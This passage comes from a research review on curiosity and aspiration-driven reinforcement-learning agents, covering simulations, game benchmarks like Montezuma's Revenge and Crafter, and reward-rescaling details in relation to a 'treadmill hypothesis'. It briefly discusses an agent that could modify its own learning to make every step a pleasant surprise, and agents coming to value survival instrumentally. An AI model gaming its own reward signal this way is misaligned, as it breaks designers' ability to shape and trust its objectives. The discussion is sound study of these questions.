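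| Terms in the agent's reward | Food stays put | Food moves every 1,250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison with ρ only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

When the food doesn't move, comparison accounts for almost all of the gain. The gain from expectation alone is small compared with the variation between runs, and adding expectation to comparison doesn't help.

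A row of four cells shows why comparison works so well. The agent starts at the left, the food is at the right, and ρ is 0.95. An empty cell gives a reward of −0.95, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimated value of the first action the agent tries there drops from zero to −0.095. Untried actions are still at zero, so they look better. The agent keeps moving to new cells until it reaches the food, which gives a reward of 0.05, and stays there. An agent with only the task reward must find the food by chance.

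So the comparison agent explores because it expects too much of whatever it hasn't tried. Under the update rule, adding ρ/(1 − γ) to all of its estimates gives an ordinary agent with no aspiration level, whose estimates start at that high value. The two agents make the same choices at every step if the aspiration level ρ is fixed and there is no expectation term. Dubey and colleagues' claim that comparison can't be reduced to such optimistic starting values is right only when ρ changes during the agent's life or an expectation term is present.

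### When does such an agent come to rest?

The comparison agent in the first world finds the food and stays there for the rest of its life, apart from slips and random moves. Its aspiration level doesn't drive it to leave, because the food's reward exceeds that level.

A higher aspiration level, ρ, could make the agent leave the food. Suppose the food lies in an endless corridor and gives 1 per step, with ρ subtracted from each reward and γ = 0.99. If ρ is 0.9, the value of staying at the food approaches 10, and the agent stays. If ρ is 1.1, the value of staying approaches −10, while untried actions are still valued at zero, so the agent eventually leaves. It will also leave any other food of the same quality. In a finite world it would run out of untried actions and return to the food, since subtracting ρ from every reward doesn't change which cell is best.

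This agent would behave open-endedly without a habituating reward, because the food gives r − ρ on every visit and never fades. Conversely, a habituating reward produced no noticeable extra exploration in another version of the experiment, where the agent was moved to a random cell each time it reached the food and so had to learn routes from everywhere. The expectation-only agent got small boosts of reward from its first few visits to the food and then returned to a steady level, which Dubey and colleagues call "akin to the hedonic treadmill". It collected 385 units of food in its life, while the agent with only the task reward collected 383 and the comparison agent collected 772.

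Adaptation did help when the food moved, because the agents that adapted placed less value on staying at the food and unlearned that value faster. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.95 and all weights at 1, the fully learned value of staying at the food is 100 for the task-reward agent, 5 for the comparison agent and about 1.04 for the agent with both expectation and comparison. If the food then disappears and each agent waits there with a learning rate of 0.1, the task-reward agent takes almost 700 steps to lose half of its estimate. The comparison agent's estimate reaches zero in about 50 steps, and that of the agent with both terms in about 7.

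The expectation term mainly makes an agent quicker to give up on a source that no longer gives reward. In the full experiment, it raised the comparison agent's score from 2,669 to 2,846. Even that gain is a little uncertain, because each score comes from the best of many settings, and two terms allowed more settings than one.

### Aversion to food, and aspirations that rise

Comparison has a drawback when rewards are sparse. Dubey and colleagues enlarged the grid to 13 by 13 cells and again moved the agent to a random cell whenever it reached the food. The comparison agent collected 103 units, while an agent that also had the expectation term collected 130.

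To find out what had gone wrong, they simplified the world so that the agent always returned to the same starting cell. In this world, the comparison agent developed something like an aversion to food. It took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Every meal sent it back to the start, an empty cell that fell short of the aspiration level, so the estimated value of the start dropped a little further each time. The estimate for eating includes the value of the next state, so the low value of the start lowered that estimate too.

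The expectation term prevents this. Once the agent expects a negative value at the start, a reward of zero is better than expected, so the term becomes positive and stops the estimate from sinking further. The expectation term raised the average from 132 to 145, as did lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life.

In other tasks, the best aspiration level rises over time. Dubey and colleagues also tested agents on ten levers with random payoffs. When each lever's average payoff drifted throughout the agent's life, the best schedule started the aspiration level ρ at 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 per step. It reached 26.5 by step 5,000, although the agent received only about 7 per step on average over its life. The agent collected more than any of its rivals (34,609, against 32,220 with the task reward alone), even though its own reward, counted relative to its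 aspiration, kept falling.

This is the closest of their simulations to the human treadmill. It shows that a rising standard can be useful in a changing world, but not that such a standard would develop by itself, because the designer chose the schedule by searching for the one that worked best.

The lever task also included UCB, a standard method that uses something close to a novelty bonus. It adds √(2·log t/N) to each lever's average payoff, where N is the number of times the agent has pulled that lever and t is the total number of pulls so far. With fixed payoffs, UCB collected 4,876, more than the agents with a rising aspiration level (4,796), a fixed one (4,649) or none (4,384). But when the payoffs were shuffled halfway through, the comparison agents, which are guided by dissatisfaction, did better than UCB from then on.

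Dubey and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain overconsumption in people. But their agents could only stand on food or pull levers and had nothing to store or build up, so the experiments don't test whether dissatisfaction leads agents to acquire resources.

### Goals that lose their pull

In these simulations, the designer decides what counts as reward and the agent seeks it. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes an agent that chooses its own goals. Gershman wants each goal to stop attracting the agent once the agent has mastered it.

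The agent works on two levels. On the lower one it pursues a goal state g, with a reward of 1 whenever it is in g and 0 otherwise. On the upper one it picks the goal. If it picked the goal with the highest value, it would choose the nearest achievable one again and again. Instead it picks the goal with the highest expected prediction error, which is the expected value of

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

where δₜ is the prediction error at step t, R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ). Here R is the reward for the goal and V̂ is the agent's estimate of the value of each state. If V̂ stays fixed while we add up the errors, most of the terms cancel, because the +γV̂(s₁) in the first error meets a −γV̂(s₁) in the second, and so on. The result is

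V(s) − V̂(s)

the true value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's estimate of it.

Suppose one goal has a true value of 50 and the agent estimates it correctly. Another has a true value of 10, but the agent thinks it is worth 2. The expected prediction errors are 0 and 8, so the agent pursues the less valuable goal. Once it learns that this goal is worth 10, that error also falls to 0 and the agent moves on. The agent avoids goals it overrates, because their expected errors are negative. The comparison agent on the grid, by contrast, explored because it overrated everything it hadn't tried.

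Gershman claims that an agent like this will keep choosing goals it doesn't yet know how to achieve, and that this leads to "truly open-ended learning". He has not tested this with an agent, and he says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm. There are at least two reasons to doubt his claim.

The first is that the agent has no access to V. If it did, it would correct V̂, and every goal would immediately stop attracting it. It needs to predict which of its estimates are too low, but not by how much. Gershman mentions an existing algorithm that learns to predict the errors, so this may be possible, but it adds another estimate that can be wrong.

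The other is that goals can run out. With a finite list of learnable goals, every estimate eventually becomes accurate and no goal attracts the agent. Gershman also gives a version that mixes value with prediction error, V − (1 − α)V̂, where α is now a weight between 0 and 1. When the estimates are accurate, this becomes αV, and the agent pursues the most valuable goal it knows. With α = 0.1, the goal worth 50 gives 5 and the mastered goal worth 10 gives 1, so the agent returns to the more valuable goal and can stay with it. Even an endless list might not be enough, because an agent that learned to judge new goals accurately before trying them would have no reason to try them, much as the robot in the corridor of painted walls eventually ran out of bonus.

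Gershman cites the 1978 finding that lottery winners are not happier in general, but the Swedish results on life satisfaction make this evidence less convincing. He also reviews experiments on behaviour, which fit his proposal more directly. People tend to prefer tasks at which they are improving. In one study, children aged four and five could take a pencil within easy reach or jump for one higher up the wall. Most took the easy one when an adult asked them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump when the adult invited them to play. On his account, jumping taught them more about what they could do. It may also just have been more fun, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

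*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) simulates agents whose rewards change without a designer's intervention. The agents eat, reproduce and die in a small artificial ecosystem, and parents pass on reward weights that they have updated from their own experience and expectations. The population abandoned a behaviour that was rewarded at first but turned out to be harmful, and responded appropriately to new objects. The weights can rise as well as fall, so these rewards don't simply fade with familiarity. Fully grown agents store surplus energy, but only because a fixed rule of the simulation makes them, so the result doesn't show whether they would choose to build up reserves.

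### Happiness as surprise

Daswani and Leike had already used the prediction error to define an agent's happiness. An agent is happy at a given step if the reward it receives plus the future reward it now expects is more than it expected before. In their account, happiness comes from luck and from pessimism about the world. An agent that knows the world can't be overly pessimistic, and its good and bad luck cancel out on average, so its expected happiness is zero. In a deterministic world there is no luck, so once the agent has learned everything, its happiness is exactly zero at every step.

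Daswani and Leike offer their definition of happiness as an explanation of the hedonic treadmill. On this account, people return to their baseline after a big change because they learn to predict their new circumstances correctly. Daswani and Leike acknowledge that the definition doesn't explain why some people have a higher baseline than others.

For the treadmill hypothesis, the important point is that this agent still maximises reward and not happiness. Take a robot that earns 1 per step in a cell it knows perfectly, with γ = 0.99. The cell has a value of 100, so the robot's happiness at each step is

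1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0

The agent's happiness has faded completely, yet it has no reason to leave the cell, which still gives it as much reward as ever. Satisfaction can therefore return to a baseline without causing restless behaviour. Gershman gets restless behaviour by making the agent pursue prediction error, which is nearly the same quantity as happiness here.

Daswani and Leike warn that an agent maximising its own happiness could modify its learning so that its estimates stayed below anything the world could deliver, making every step a pleasant surprise. Such an agent could stay in one cell and never get used to it. Gershman thinks his agent would be hard to corrupt this way, because slower learning would also reduce the value it obtains. That argument is strongest when the agent gives some weight to value. If it maximised only prediction error, and could get the full value of a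 goal while keeping its estimate at zero, the goal would never become less rewarding.

The evidence that human happiness tracks surprise is also mixed. Rutledge and colleagues had 18,420 people play a gambling game on their phones and rate their happiness every few rounds. Recent prediction errors strongly predicted the ratings, which Gershman takes as support for his view. When Daswani and Leike reanalysed the data, happiness as they define it had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model in which happiness was just accumulated reward. They call their analysis inconclusive. The average expected reward in the game was close to zero, so reward and surprise were nearly the same.

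### Would we want to build an AI this way?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a writer on AI safety, asks whether it would be right to create a mind that wins the lottery, is very happy at first and returns to its earlier level of happiness within six months. He argues that evolution made us believe wealth will bring happiness without making this true, because contentment is rarely the best strategy for survival. A programmer doesn't have to copy that. Yudkowsky sees something noble in aspirations without limit, so he doesn't recommend contentment, but he thinks that "open-ended aspirations should be matched by open-ended happiness".

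The simulations suggest that it may be hard for an agent to perform well and be happy. Dubey and colleagues treat the reward an agent gives itself as a rough stand-in for its happiness, and in most of their simulated worlds the best-performing agents were moderately unhappy. Agents with very low aspirations were happy but performed badly.

We have seen, though, that a designer can reproduce the behaviour of an agent with a fixed aspiration level by removing the aspiration level and starting the agent's estimates high. With ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, they would all start at 90. This agent receives 0 in an empty cell where the comparison agent receives −0.9, so by Dubey and colleagues' measure it is happier at every step, even though the two behave identically. Daswani and Leike's definition uses prediction error, and by that definition the agent is no happier. It expects 90 when it enters its first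 empty cell and finds nothing, so its prediction error is 0 + 0.99 × 90 − 90 = −0.9, the same as the comparison agent's.

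## Game experiments with agents driven by curiosity

Researchers often test curious agents in video games, partly because games come with a score. They can train an agent on intrinsic reward alone, with the score hidden from it, and then see how many points it earns.

### 54 environments without a task reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose only reward was the prediction error of a forward model. The 54 environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player Pong with the agent on both sides, two tasks for simulated robots and two mazes.

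Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, so the better agents predicted features of the screen instead. Some used the output of a network with fixed random weights, and others used inverse-dynamics features, as in the design by Pathak and colleagues. The agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and those with random features in 70 per cent. For most of the training run, the figures were about 71 and 67 per cent. If curiosity had no bearing on the score, we would expect the agents to beat random play in about half of the games.

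In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick that disappears makes the remaining pattern more complicated. A curiosity-driven agent kept hitting bricks because the results were hard to predict, and it scored points as a by-product. In *Super Mario Bros.*, with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

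In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens when the score has little to do with what the agent explores, or when the agent explores inefficiently. Where curiosity does earn points, they give some of the credit to game designers, who guide players by placing new things to discover along the path to success.

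Other data partly support this. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) measured the variety of screens that agents reached in 26 combinations of agent and game. This variety correlated at 0.54 with the game's reward, so it accounts for about 29 per cent of the variance in reward. It correlated much more strongly, at 0.89, with how closely an agent's screens overlapped with those of human players.

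A rising score is therefore weak evidence of open-ended behaviour, and an agent can also keep playing without raising its score. In ordinary Pong, the curious agent's score levelled off while its games kept getting longer, because it was maximising the number of bounces. When both players were curious agents, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator, which started cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding. The agent kept playing, but the thousandth stroke of a rally is hardly newer than the hundredth, so it was more like the robot circling its 25 cells than the one walking down an endless corridor.

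### Survival without a survival reward

These agents also learned to avoid dying, although they were not explicitly rewarded for surviving. Learning algorithms usually receive a signal when an episode ends and treat all reward after that point as zero, which gives an agent with any positive reward a reason to stay alive. In Breakout, a reward of 1 for each step alive is enough to produce a high score. Burda and colleagues removed the signal to rule out this simpler explanation, so death was just another transition between screens for their agent, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

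Dying usually brings a curiosity-driven agent little novelty reward, because it sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, dying also restores the original wall of bricks.

Suppose a robot in an endless corridor earns 1 for each new cell, and death returns it to the start, 50 cells back. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, walking on is worth 100. Dying is worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 60, since the robot must first cross those 50 cells again. A robot that had just set out would lose almost nothing by dying, and the loss grows the further it gets.

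The result supports one part of the instrumental argument from the theoretical section, that an agent rewarded only for novelty can come to value survival. But that value depends on where dying takes the agent. If Burda and colleagues' explanation is right, an agent should be willing to die when death takes it somewhere unfamiliar. They describe no condition in which this happened, which would have tested the explanation directly.

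Designers can also influence how cautious the agent is. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues imagine a player, Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If a game over reduced her future reward to zero, she might never take the risk. But she only has to replay the beginning, which is dull. When the researchers let the agent count the novelty it could find after a game over, it explored more rooms.

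### The noisy TV

Burda and colleagues also tested the noisy TV thought experiment in practice. They used a maze of nine rooms, where the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent never found the goal with the task reward alone, but it typically learned to reach it every time when they added curiosity.

They then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently.

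This is attraction without a treadmill. On a treadmill, the agent leaves familiar things because they give less and less reward, whereas the TV, like a fair coin, stays just as unpredictable however often the agent presses the button, so the agent has a reason to stay. An observer who saw it pressing the button all day might call it restless, but its reward hasn't faded and it isn't looking for anything new. (The experiment measured how slowly the agent learned the task, and not how long it spent at the screen.)

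Burda and colleagues saw no such effect in their ordinary games. It appeared later, in experiments that compared random network distillation with an agent that used a forward model. Their version of *Montezuma's Revenge* sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so an agent near the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the next one. The forward-model agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It scored 400 on average, while the agent with random network distillation scored 8,152.

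Random network distillation avoided this trap, but Oh and colleagues report that it is still vulnerable to noisy TVs. One possible reason is that every new frame of static is something the agent has never seen.

In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a network to match each state and action with the states that later followed it, and they reward the agent more where this matching is difficult. Static that looks the same at all times doesn't help with the matching, so the network can ignore it. They report that adding noise left the agent's performance unchanged.

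Their reward also favours different places than a count bonus does. In an idealised analysis, it is the sum of a term for how spread out the possible futures are and a term for how familiar the states in those futures are. It therefore favours familiar places many steps away over places the agent has never visited. For a simplified setting, Mohamed and colleagues also find no stable distribution of visited states that the agent could easily settle into, so the places it visits keep changing during training. This is close to a formal argument for restlessness, but it would also fit an agent that cycled through old places.

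### Montezuma's Revenge

The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has 24 rooms, with keys, locked doors and many ways to die. A random agent picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. An agent trained with random network distillation and no task reward consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21.

To reach new rooms, the agent had to pick up keys and open doors, which also earned points. In the best setting, four of five runs reached a top score of 6,700 but didn't keep scoring that high. Burda and colleagues explain that the agent had no incentive to keep using the same objects once this became repetitive. This is good evidence that the reward faded and that the fading changed the agent's behaviour.

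With the task reward added, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and passed the level once. The bonus didn't help in every game. In Solaris the agent with the bonus scored slightly less than the one without, and in Pitfall! neither found any positive reward.

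The observation most relevant to the treadmill hypothesis is that once the agent had collected all the task reward it knew how to get reliably, it often settled into what Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such dangerous states remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to get into.

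When the agent had no more task reward within reach, it repeated a few acts that were less familiar than the alternatives, as the count-bonus robot does in a closed room. It didn't rest or set off for new places, although most runs still had rooms left to find. It also risked its life, whereas the agents in the 54 environments learned to avoid death. The two findings are compatible because a bonus for rare states can lead an agent to avoid a dull restart but seek a near miss. In one recorded episode, the bonus rose sharply both when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and when it lost a life.

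### How an agent loses its way back

One possible reason an agent would keep jumping over a skull while whole rooms remained unexplored is detachment, which *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes with two mazes. The agent starts each episode between them. It happens to enter the western maze first, and the novelty bonus leads it through about half of that maze. Then a few random actions take it into the eastern maze, which is also full of novelty, and it explores that one completely.

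A large bonus remains halfway into the western maze, but the agent has already used up the bonus along the path to that point, so there is no bonus near the entrance to draw it back. It probably no longer remembers the way either, because a neural network that trains on new experience tends to lose what it learned from old experience. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the problem as the difficulty of maintaining a correct value for a distant area that the agent no longer visits. *First return, then explore* (2020) defines it as losing track of interesting areas to explore from.

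An agent with perfect value estimates wouldn't suffer from detachment, because the distant bonus would raise the value of the whole path to it. Detachment happens when the learned values no longer reflect that bonus. It is therefore a clear way in which the treadmill hypothesis's second claim, that the agent never rests, can fail in practice. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that slowly restoring the bonus might not help, since the agent could repeat the same cycle indefinitely.

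The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how it got there. It chooses one, returns to it without trying anything new on the way, and then explores from there. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored over 43,000 points without any game-specific knowledge, compared with about 11,500 for the best methods with intrinsic rewards at the time.

The scores fit the detachment explanation but don't prove it, and Ecoffet and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Their algorithm had another advantage because it could reset the simulator to an earlier position during training. It also avoids what they call derailment, in which an agent tries to return to a promising place but its own random actions knock it off the route. Still, an agent that remembers where it stopped can keep exploring after the bonus along the way has gone.

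### Wood, stone and water in Crafter

The most detailed evidence on whether curious agents gather resources comes from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game, in which the player can collect wood, stone, coal and iron and use them to build tables, furnaces and tools. Food, water and rest run down over time, and the player loses health when any of them reaches zero, so an agent that does nothing will die.

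Hafner trained two agents without a task reward. One used random network distillation (RND). The other, Plan2Explore, learns a model of the game and plans towards the imagined situations it predicts it would learn most from. Three other agents (Rainbow, PPO and DreamerV2) received the game's task reward, and another acted at random. Each agent had a million steps. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent did each thing at least once.

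| | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 92.7 |
| Place a table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 52.3 | 66.1 | 85.7 |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 21.1 | 59.6 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 42.7 |
| Collect coal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 14.7 |
| Collect a sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 97.4 | 66.7 | 86.6 |
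| Drink water | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 80.0 |

The curious agents collected wood in about twice as many episodes as the random agent and placed tables almost four times as often. They also drank water more often than two of the three agents with a task reward. So curiosity alone leads to some gathering and crafting. Part of the difference may come from the curious agents surviving longer, which gives them more time in each episode to find a tree.

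However, the effect is small compared with that of the task reward. The cleanest comparison is between Plan2Explore and DreamerV2, because Hafner built Plan2Explore on DreamerV2 and kept the same settings. DreamerV2 collected wood in twice as many episodes as Plan2Explore, placed a table in five times as many and collected stone in about 85 times as many. The curious agents were also less likely to use what they had collected. They placed a table, which requires wood, in about a third of the episodes in which they had collected wood, compared with 80 per cent for PPO and 92 per cent for DreamerV2.

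Curiosity also did not increase every kind of gathering. The random agent collected saplings, which can grow into food, more often than either curious agent did. This may be because picking up a sapling soon becomes familiar, or simply because the curious agents spent less time on grass.

The task reward in this comparison gives the agent 1 the first time it achieves each of 22 things in an episode, and nothing for repeating them. It also adds or subtracts 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost. Most of the reward is therefore a first-visit bonus that resets every episode, with the designer choosing which events count as visits. So the agents with a task reward gathered more because the designer had picked useful events to reward, not because their reward never faded.

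Hafner also trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps. The agent dug shelters and closed the entrances with stones. Sometimes it planted many saplings, defended them from monsters and ate the fruit, which gave it a steady supply of food. Of all the behaviour in these experiments, this looks most like building up resources, but the agent had no novelty bonus. The task reward gave it 1 for the first sapling it planted in an episode and nothing for the others, so it presumably planted the rest for food.

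### Minecraft and more recent experiments

An earlier experiment in Minecraft gave a different result. Matusch and colleagues used a version of the game that rewards chopping and collecting wood, and compared five agents over 12 million frames each. The agent with random network distillation and no task reward earned the most wood reward, more than the same agent with the task reward added and more than PPO with the task reward alone.

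This result is hard to weigh because it is a single total for each agent, whereas Hafner ran each method in Crafter ten times. The agents with a task reward may also have learned poorly from it, in which case the curious agent's lead would be weak evidence of how strongly novelty encourages gathering. Still, the result shows that a curious agent can sometimes gather more of a resource than an agent rewarded for gathering it.

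In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) returned to Crafter with a slightly easier version. They let 24 adults and 26 children play for up to 20 minutes without telling them about any goal. They also trained two kinds of agent on intrinsic rewards and one on a task reward, 13 times each. The agent with the task reward again did better than the curious ones on most measures of exploration, such as the number of different achievements unlocked. Adults did better than the curious agents on every measure, and the agents needed over 100 times as much experience as people to reach similar performance.

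The study also used entropy to track how varied each player's experience was. Each state consisted of what the player was facing, what was in the inventory and any improvement in health, food, water or energy. For both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off. Entropy would flatten even for a player who kept finding new states at a steady rate, so the levelling off does not by itself show a loss of interest in new things. If a player spends equal time in every state, going from 100 states to 200 raises the entropy by the same amount as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

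Lidayan and colleagues found that empowerment, a measure of how much a player's actions influence what happens next, kept rising at a steady rate in all groups. The measure adds up influence over all the situations a player has experienced, so it tends to grow as the player tries more of the game. The rise therefore does not show that any agent sought influence as a means to novelty.

Work in larger worlds has mostly combined curiosity with a task reward. *Craftax* (2024) presents a bigger game in the same style, with elements of the dungeon game NetHack, and tests adding several novelty bonuses to the task reward. In the same game, *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) trains agents for a billion steps each. Its method, which has no novelty bonus, performed about as well as agents that had one. Mohamed and colleagues, however, trained agents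 without a task reward in Craftax-Classic, and report that these agents reached a wider range of states than agents trained with earlier methods. That result measures exploration but not how much the agents kept in reserve. No one appears to have published a measurement of what agents gather in NetHack when their only reward is intrinsic.

### Why these games say little about stockpiling

Testing for stockpiling means checking whether an agent stores more than its next trip requires. The figures from Crafter can't show this, because they count an agent that collects one piece of wood in an episode the same as one that collects fifty. The game keeps an exact count of the inventory, so researchers could measure it.

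The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* happens to work much like a stockpiling test. It has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key. The last room is behind two doors, so to reach it a player must save two keys and leave at least two of the easier doors shut. Burda and colleagues found that their agent rarely did this, and then only by chance. It used its keys on the first doors it came to, which gave it an immediate task reward.

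This counts against the idea that a novelty bonus alone makes agents save for later, at least for agents of this kind. But an agent that has never seen the last room has little basis for valuing it, and this one probably discounted later rewards too heavily to wait. The experiments with both rewards generally used a discount factor of 0.99 for the bonus. If the last room were 500 steps away, its bonus would have to be about 150 times as large as an immediate one to be worth the same, compared with only about 1.6 times at a discount factor of 0.999. An agent that can plan a long way ahead might therefore save its keys where this one didn't.

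Resets reduce the value of a stockpile further. In Crafter, an episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps, and the next one starts with an empty inventory. An agent loses everything it has saved, but it also gets a new, randomly generated map for free. If its bonus treated that map as unfamiliar, dying could even be a cheaper way to find something new than making a long journey with plenty of supplies. (One of the players in the study by Lidayan and colleagues wondered aloud about trying to "figure out what happens when i die".)

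If an agent did hoard, it might also be because the hoard itself was novel, as with the robot's first few batteries, since Crafter shows the inventory on the screen. Researchers could avoid this by hiding the inventory from the part of the program that computes the bonus but not from the part that chooses actions.

A direct test would also need a world that continues after a setback and has new regions that take more and more supplies to reach. It would need to compare the curiosity-driven agent with an equally patient agent that has an ordinary task reward. No published game experiment appears to meet these conditions.

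## How training methods renew or remove the bonus, from game agents to language models

In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues rescaled the curious agents' prediction errors before using them as rewards, because a reward whose typical size keeps changing is hard to learn from. Such rescaling can determine whether a fading bonus loses its influence on the agent, though papers usually list it among the practical details.

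### Dividing the bonus by its own spread

Burda and colleagues divided each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted sum of rewards. A running estimate can use only recent data or all data since training began. Suppose bonuses average 1 early in training, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and later average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For simplicity, the table shows bonuses divided by their own standard deviation rather than the discounted sum's.

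| | Raw bonus | Divisor from recent data | Divisor from all data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Later, when half of all data is early data | 0.1 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Much later, when 1% of all data is early data | 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 |

A divisor computed from recent data shrinks along with the bonus, so the rescaled bonus returns to full strength. A divisor computed from all data still reflects the large early bonuses, so the rescaled bonus at first falls even further than the raw one. But if the raw bonus then stays at 0.1, the early data make up a shrinking share of the total, and the rescaled bonus rises again.

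Dividing every bonus by the same number preserves the ranking of the cells but changes how the bonus compares with a task reward. Suppose a robot earns a task reward of 0.2 per step for staying in a cell whose own bonus has run out. The robot stays if the cells outside offer the raw bonus of 0.1, and leaves if that bonus is scaled by the divisor from recent data. With the divisor from all data, it stays at first and leaves later, although nothing outside has become more novel.

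If the bonus falls gradually, even dividing it by the standard deviation of all past bonuses removes most of the fading. In the room of 100 cells, a robot that visits every cell equally often has a count bonus of 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after 100 million. Meanwhile, the standard deviation of all its bonuses so far drops from about 0.13 to 0.0032. The rescaled bonus therefore falls from 0.76 to 0.31, a factor of about 2.5 instead of 100.

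The phrase "running estimate" fits both kinds of divisor. How far the bonus faded in these experiments depends on which kind Burda and colleagues used in the code they released with their paper.

### Rescaling within each batch

Burda and colleagues also rescaled the advantages used by their learning algorithm, PPO. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent expected. They shifted and scaled the advantages in each batch of experience to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

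Suppose three actions have advantages of 1, 0 and −1, all due to the novelty bonus. Rescaling turns these into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If every bonus later shrinks to a thousandth of its size, the advantages become 0.001, 0 and −0.001, but rescaling gives the same values as before. So when the agent has no task reward, a general decline in the bonus does not change how strongly training pushes it towards novelty. Unfamiliar states still give a larger bonus than familiar ones, and rescaling preserves that difference.

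In the room of 100 cells, we found that after 10,000 visits to each cell, the agent's reason to prefer one cell over another is a difference in bonus of about half a millionth. Batch rescaling enlarges this difference to a full-sized training signal, but it also enlarges any errors in the agent's value estimates, which by then may be much bigger than the difference. The agent's behaviour could therefore keep changing as much as before, but for reasons that have little to do with novelty.

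A task reward can prevent this. If some actions in a batch earn a task reward of 1 and others earn nothing, the task reward determines the standard deviation, and a bonus of 0.001 hardly matters. But once the agent has no more task reward to gain, actions no longer differ in task reward, and the bonus determines the scale again. The treadmill hypothesis is about this situation. A small weight β on the bonus doesn't help here, because rescaling cancels it along with the fading. Only a weight of zero removes the bonus from such a batch, if we ignore the tiny constant that programmers add to avoid dividing by zero.

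### Memories that reset, and counts the agent can see

Episodic bonuses, as we saw, return to full strength at the start of each episode. One of them, E3B, is much like the feature-based bonus from the mathematical section. In the notation of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, with ψ for the list of features, it is

ψᵀC⁻¹ψ, where C is the sum of ψψᵀ over the states in the current episode

On the floor of 25 cells, resetting the first-visit bonus each episode raises the maximum total from 25 in a lifetime to 25 per episode, or 25,000 in 1,000 episodes. The robot then always has a reason to tour the same floor again, and it keeps earning reward without finding anything new.

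Designers can also combine the two kinds of memory by multiplying the episodic bonus by a measure of lifetime novelty, as in the Atari agent Never Give Up. The combined bonus fades permanently if that measure can fall to zero, but if the measure has a minimum of 1, the episodic bonus returns in full every episode.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues leave the bonus unchanged but add the visit counts to the agent's state, so the agent can see why its rewards change. They compare learning without the counts to learning from a reward that follows one rule on odd steps and another on even steps. An agent that can't tell which kind of step it is on can't choose the best action, however long it trains. For E3B, they give the agent the matrix C instead of the counts.

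A robot that sees its visit counts can learn a single rule, "go to the least visited cell", which stays correct as the counts grow, whereas one that sees only its position has to unlearn its route every time the bonus along it wears off. Including the counts gives the state far more possible values, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that neural networks cope better with a large state than with a changing reward. They report that their method improved exploration with several kinds of bonus, including in three-dimensional mazes and in worlds generated afresh each time. For the treadmill hypothesis, this means a fading bonus may drive exploration more reliably when the agent can see it fading.

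### Schedules and separate policies

The most direct way to end an agent's drive for novelty is to reduce the weight of the bonus on a schedule, which Caron and colleagues allow for. They warn that a lasting intrinsic reward may make the final policy differ from the best one for the task.

They also mention that the weighted bonus can be viewed as the solution to a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises the task reward while collecting at least some fixed amount of intrinsic reward. Enforcing this constraint throughout training would renew the bonus, because each bonus would shrink as the agent became familiar with its world, and the weight would have to rise for the agent to keep meeting the requirement.

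Another option is to train two policies, one that explores and one that learns the task from the resulting experience. The designer can then deploy only the second policy, which learned from the task reward. Creus Castanyer and colleagues discuss earlier work that took this approach, and they note that it complicates training and that the exploring policy is still trained on a changing reward.

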